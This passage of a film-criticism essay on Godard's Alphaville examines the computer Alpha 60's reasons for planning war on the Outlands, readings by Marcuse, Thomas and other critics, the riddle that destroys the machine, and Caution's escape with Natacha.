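The city sends people it thinks it can reclaim to HLMs, which in the film stands for *hôpitaux de longue maladie*, or hospitals for long illnesses. The patients undergo "operations of mechanics and propaganda", and those who respond well can return to society. Godard shows only a tower block, without any wards or treatment. French audiences of 1965 would have recognised the joke, since in France HLM stands for *habitations à loyer modéré*, the state-subsidised flats that went up in tower blocks around Paris in the 1960s.

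Others kill themselves. Dickson tells Caution that quite a few people do, and the landlord of his hotel has been pressing him to hurry up. Bright Lights Film Journal sees this pressure as the regime's first method, with execution for those who hold out. The state has to do almost nothing, because neighbours push people into it. The poets whose writing Alpha 60 codes also tend to kill themselves. Gómez Muller argues that the coded poems survive only as rules for producing effects on people, which a government can use.

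### A state or a habit of mind?

Bright Lights Film Journal interprets this through Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher who published *One-Dimensional Man* in the United States in 1964. Marcuse argued that advanced industrial societies dominate people without seeming to, by presenting every arrangement as the technically sensible one and satisfying enough wants to make opposition look irrational. People then think in one dimension, meaning they can describe what exists but cannot judge it against anything else. In one of his examples, a factory worker complains about his conditions, and management treats the complaint as a problem with that particular factory, so nobody asks about factories in general. Natacha does the same when she blames the city's sadness on a lack of electricity.

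The parallel is close, although Godard is unlikely to have taken it from Marcuse's book, which did not come out in French until 1968. It works best for the hotel, with its pills and constant offers of service, and less well for the pool. The society Marcuse describes controls people mainly by keeping them comfortable and has little need for terror, whereas Alphaville has machine guns and its people are unhappy.

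John Thomas, reviewing the film in *Film Quarterly*, called it "basically psychological rather than political", an attack on the modern habit of judging experience by intellect at the expense of feeling. He also wrote that interpretation of the film was superfluous, though he went on to interpret it. Silverman and Farocki come close to his reading when they describe Alphaville as a state of mind. They add that nobody is born there and that people arrive when reason has driven out their emotions.

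Thomas's view accounts well for the ban on "why" and for Natacha, who polices herself and starts to recover while Alpha 60 is still in full control. If the state alone had caused her condition, she should not have been able to improve before it fell. But Thomas says little about the hospitals, the numbers on people's necks or the man who died for crying, all of which require officials. Marcuse's theory can explain both self-policing and official enforcement, because it treats the habit of mind as something that institutions produce and protect. Natacha's recovery also fits his theory, since it depends on a book that Dickson had kept under his pillow and on an agent from another country who gives it to her.

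## Why does Alpha 60 plan to attack the Outlands, and what destroys it?

Alpha 60 plans to invade the Outlands, where most of the ordinary people it has not yet changed live. Viewers have to piece together its reasons from remarks scattered over the second half of the film.

### The case for war

About an hour into the film, Alpha 60 says that ordinary men are "unworthy of the position they occupy in the world", in the English that Watkin quotes. It says this conclusion follows automatically from an analysis of their past, so they must be destroyed, "which is to say, transformed". Some twenty minutes later it tells Caution that the mutants are a race superior to ordinary men, whom Alphaville has already almost eliminated. Watkin hears an echo of Nazism in "superior race". Gómez Muller explains the mutants as purely logical people whom the city has purged of emotion. Caution keeps calling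 the inhabitants mutants, as Layh points out in *Jean-Luc Godard, Alphaville, une étrange aventure de Lemmy Caution (1965)*, so Alpha 60 may be accepting an insult as a title.

These remarks explain why Alpha 60 wants to be rid of ordinary people, but not why it plans a war. According to Glenn Erickson's review *Alphaville – 4K* (2024), Alphaville is preparing to attack because, by its logic, the Outlands will one day invade. This is Erickson's summary, and although Gómez Muller and Watkin both quote the computer at length, neither includes a line like it. The fear has some basis in the story, since the Outlands had sent other agents before Caution and his own mission is hostile. Gómez Muller adds that they sent him because they knew Alphaville was a threat. Each side can therefore cite the other's preparations as a reason for its own, so predicting an invasion makes one more likely.

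Second Sight Cinema's *Godard and Karina* describes a motive that does not depend on an invasion. Alpha 60 wants to remove all possibility of failure and cannot feel secure while anything alive is outside its control. The Outlands are the largest thing it cannot yet plan. This motive fits the dialogue better. When Caution calls the plan impossible, the computer replies that it "shall calculate, so that failure is impossible", in the wording of Bright Lights Film Journal's *Technocratic Totalitarianism*.

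Alpha 60's argument fails on its own terms. Alpha 60 condemns ordinary people on the evidence of their past, but its mutants were ordinary people before the city transformed them, so they have the same past and should get the same verdict. If their transformation exempts them, then a person's past does not settle his worth, and Alpha 60 cannot use it as evidence against everyone else.

"Unworthy" is an odd word for Alpha 60 to use. Its records can show what people did and perhaps what they will do next, but they can't show what position people deserve unless somebody adds a standard of worth. Defending that standard means answering the kind of "why" question that Alphaville forbids.

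Alpha 60 also treats "destroyed" and "transformed" as equivalents, although the city sends some people to hospitals to try to change them and kills others at a swimming pool. If transformation is enough, war is a clumsy way to achieve it. According to Unifrance, Caution learns that Swedes, Germans and Americans assimilate well, so Outlanders already change without a war. If the lecture on time is right that no harm can take the present away from anyone, the citizens also have nothing to lose in an invasion.

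### Strikes, family quarrels and a new science

Alphaville is already working against its enemies from within. Caution passes through a place called Grand Omega Minus, which sends brainwashed people to the other "galaxies" to start strikes, revolutions, family rows and student revolts. The name probably comes from the omega-minus, a particle that physicists discovered in early 1964, a year before the shoot.

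The family rows are included as a joke, but everything on the list depends on anger. Alphaville, as a city of pure logic, has tried to remove anger from its agents, yet they have to provoke it in other people. Somebody in the city must still understand anger well enough to plan the work.

Von Braun promises a science that will make atomic power look ridiculous, but he does not say what it is. Given his past, it is presumably a weapon, and one stronger than an atomic bomb would leave very few people alive to transform.

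Caution also hears that his knowledge of the Outlands could help the invasion. Seeking such information is sensible military practice, but it undermines the promise that failure is impossible. Alphaville's calculations would depend on a man who has been lying since he signed the hotel register, and the chief engineer has admitted that they know nothing about this one visitor.

### Dickson's instruction and the riddle

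As he was dying, the agent Dickson told Caution to make Alpha 60 destroy itself and to save those who weep. Caution wrote this down, and Layh transcribes his note. In translation it reads roughly: destroy 60 by itself, save those (or the woman) who weep, kill V., tenderness. "V." is evidently von Braun. The note appears briefly on screen just as Natacha is listing the words that have vanished from the dictionary, and it contains two of them, "weep" and "tenderness".

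In the second interrogation, Alpha 60 promises to calculate until failure is impossible, and Caution answers that he will fight "so that failure is possible". Bright Lights Film Journal admires the courage of this reply, but Caution also has the easier task, because Alpha 60 is claiming certainty and one failure anywhere would prove it wrong. In the same exchange, Alpha 60 tells him that it is logical to condemn him to death, and he swears at its logic.

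Caution also sets Alpha 60 a riddle about something that never changes by day or by night. Its past represents its future, and "it advances in a straight line, yet it ends by coming full circle", as Watkin gives it in English. The riddle joins the circle from Alpha 60's lecture to the straight line that the lecture left out. The computer replies that it does not know the answer, but several of its circuits are looking and it will find it. Caution warns that if it does, it will destroy itself, because it will have become "my kin, my brother".

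The phrase comes from "To the Reader", the poem that opens Charles Baudelaire's *The Flowers of Evil* (1857). Baudelaire lists human vices, names boredom as the ugliest, and calls the "hypocrite reader" his likeness and his brother, because the reader knows boredom too. Caution leaves out "hypocrite", but his offer still isn't a compliment, because a computer that became his brother would share people's troubles as well as whatever is good about them.

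### Von Braun's offer and death

Caution then shoots the men guarding him and escapes. Watkin points out that Caution is copying the computer's methods, since he kills its protectors just after it announces that he will be killed.

When Caution reaches von Braun, each man tries to recruit the other. Von Braun offers Caution a galaxy to rule if he joins Alphaville. Caution, whose orders allow him to take von Braun alive, invites him back to the Outlands (Kinolab, *Professor von Braun*). Caution admits that he is afraid of death, but in Zissman's (2017) version of the line, in *KLUTE YOUR ENTHUSIASM (3)*, it is an everyday thing for a humble secret agent, like whiskey. Neither man changes sides. Caution shoots von Braun and lights a cigarette.

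### The last speech

Von Braun dies about seven minutes after the riddle by Watkin's timings, and Alpha 60 makes its last speech about ten minutes after the riddle by Gómez Muller's. The computer says that the present is frightful because it is irreversible and made of iron. It says that time is the substance it is made of, a river that drags it along and a tiger that tears it apart, but that the computer itself is time and the tiger. It concludes that, unfortunately for us, the world is real, "and I, to my misfortune, am I" (translated from Gómez Muller's Spanish).

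The words come, with a few changes, from the paragraph in which Borges takes back his denial of time. Borges called our destiny frightful. Alpha 60 says this of the present, which it had described in its lecture as a safe possession. After calling time a river, Borges writes "I am the river", as Zissman quotes him, but the computer calls itself time. It also says that it is itself, where Borges gave his own name.

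The speech is the best test of the answers that critics have proposed, because Alpha 60 gives it when its search is over. Gómez Muller's answer is lived time, which Bergson called duration. Nearly all of the speech is about time, which strongly supports this answer. The riddle supports it less well, because duration changes constantly while the thing in the riddle never varies.

Unifrance identifies the key as the individual self, which the citizens have lost. This fits the clues better. People take themselves to be the same person by night as by day, they judge their future from their past, and they go through life in one direction. The closed circle is the hardest clue to fit, but "I am I" does begin and end with the same word. The self also explains "brother", because Alpha 60 would need a self to be anyone's brother.

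Layh credits the power of the poetic word with bringing down the regime, while Watkin remarks that the computer's inability to compute poetry was rather convenient for Caution. Poetry is certainly part of Caution's method, since he frames his warning in Baudelaire's words, but it is weaker as the solution. Alpha 60 has already classified and coded poems without harm, and its last speech does not mention them.

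Frederic Will's study guide *Alphaville* says the answer to the riddle is happiness. That seems unlikely, because happiness varies between day and night, and a computer that had just discovered it would be unlikely to say "unfortunately" twice in one sentence. The guide also mistakenly says that the lovers fly home in a spaceship, so its account of the plot needs checking.

The most likely answer is a self made of time. This combines Gómez Muller's reading with Unifrance's, and Borges's paragraph describes such a self. It is close to the answer Oedipus gave the Sphinx in Greek myth. She asked what goes on four legs in the morning, two at noon and three in the evening; he answered "man", and she killed herself. In *Alphaville* the monster solves the man's riddle but still dies.

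### Can a riddle stop a computer?

The riddle is a technically implausible way to destroy a computer. A computer that cannot solve a problem usually keeps searching until its program ends the search or an operator stops it. Alpha 60 assigns only "several" circuits to the riddle, which should leave the others free to run the trains. Erickson calls the riddle a gimmick that 1960s science fiction copied endlessly, citing *Star Trek* and *The Prisoner*. In a 1967 episode of *The Prisoner*, the hero wrecks a supposedly all-knowing computer by asking it "Why?", the question that Alphaville bans.

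Caution warned that finding the answer would destroy Alpha 60, so the ending is less like those imitations than some accounts make it sound. In Gómez Muller's reading, which takes the warning literally, the machine discovers what time is for a human being and cannot survive the discovery. SF Encyclopedia instead has Caution meet the computer's logic with his own illogic, and refers readers to its entry on paradox. Bright Lights Film Journal likewise describes a problem that a closed system of logic cannot solve. Both accounts imply that Alpha 60 breaks down because it has no answer.

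The ending depends more on a change in Alpha 60 than on any technical fault. The computer starts to speak of fear and misfortune as its own. Erickson calls this a nervous breakdown, which fits Thomas's psychological reading of the film.

Saying "I" doesn't obviously explain why Alpha 60 is destroyed, since Borges had published nearly the same words without harm. The computer's own law against showing grief may explain it. Its last speech is a lament, so by its own standard it has acted illogically and must be destroyed. In that case, it would be carrying out Dickson's instruction exactly. Godard does not say this, but it explains the result better than an overloaded circuit does.

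Caution uses his gun to escape the building and kill von Braun, but none of these critics describes him firing at the computer, and his note lists "kill V." separately from making Alpha 60 destroy itself. The film therefore presents the riddle, rather than the shooting, as the cause of the computer's end. Von Braun's death may have helped, since it removed the man best able to repair the machine.

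### The collapse and the escape

As Alpha 60 loses control, the picture switches between positive and negative. Layh, drawing on Darke, connects this with *Nosferatu* and Jean Cocteau's *Orpheus* (1950). Both films use negative images for a crossing into the world of the dead, whereas Caution is about to cross out of it.

The city's lights malfunction, and people stagger along the corridors. Gómez Muller notices that when the computer says that time is its substance, the screen shows mutants who can neither stand nor walk, as if they had learned the same thing and could not bear it. Bright Lights Film Journal suggests that the regime had become so much a part of the citizens that they could not survive without it. In his voice-over, Caution gives the plainer explanation that they lacked light. He says that those who had not died or suffocated from the lack of it were moving about like ants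 at a mad speed. This makes Natacha's remark about the lack of electricity more literal than it sounded.

The collapse also destroys the case for war, because the supposedly superior race cannot cross a corridor without its computer. By then, the Outlands have more or less carried out the invasion in Erickson's summary by sending one man in a Ford.

Caution saves very few of those who weep. In his note, he wavered between "those" and "the woman", and the woman is the only person he takes with him. Although Godard described him as a character who brings light to people who no longer know what it is (quoted from Darke in Watkin), he leaves the others without it.

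Caution has to carry Natacha for part of the way, and in Erickson's account she cannot find the exit until he tells her to think of the word "love". As they drive off, he tells her not to look back. Erickson hears an echo of the Bible in this, presumably of Lot's wife, who looked back at Sodom and became a pillar of salt. Gómez Muller notes that Godard compared the escape with that of Orpheus and Eurydice. Caution keeps driving, whereas Orpheus looks back and loses his wife.

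In the car, Natacha says she does not know what to say and wants Caution to tell her. A citizen of Alphaville would expect to be given the words. After some hesitation, she finds them herself and says "Je vous aime" ("I love you"). Unlike Alpha 60's last sentence, which went from "I" back to "I", hers includes another person.
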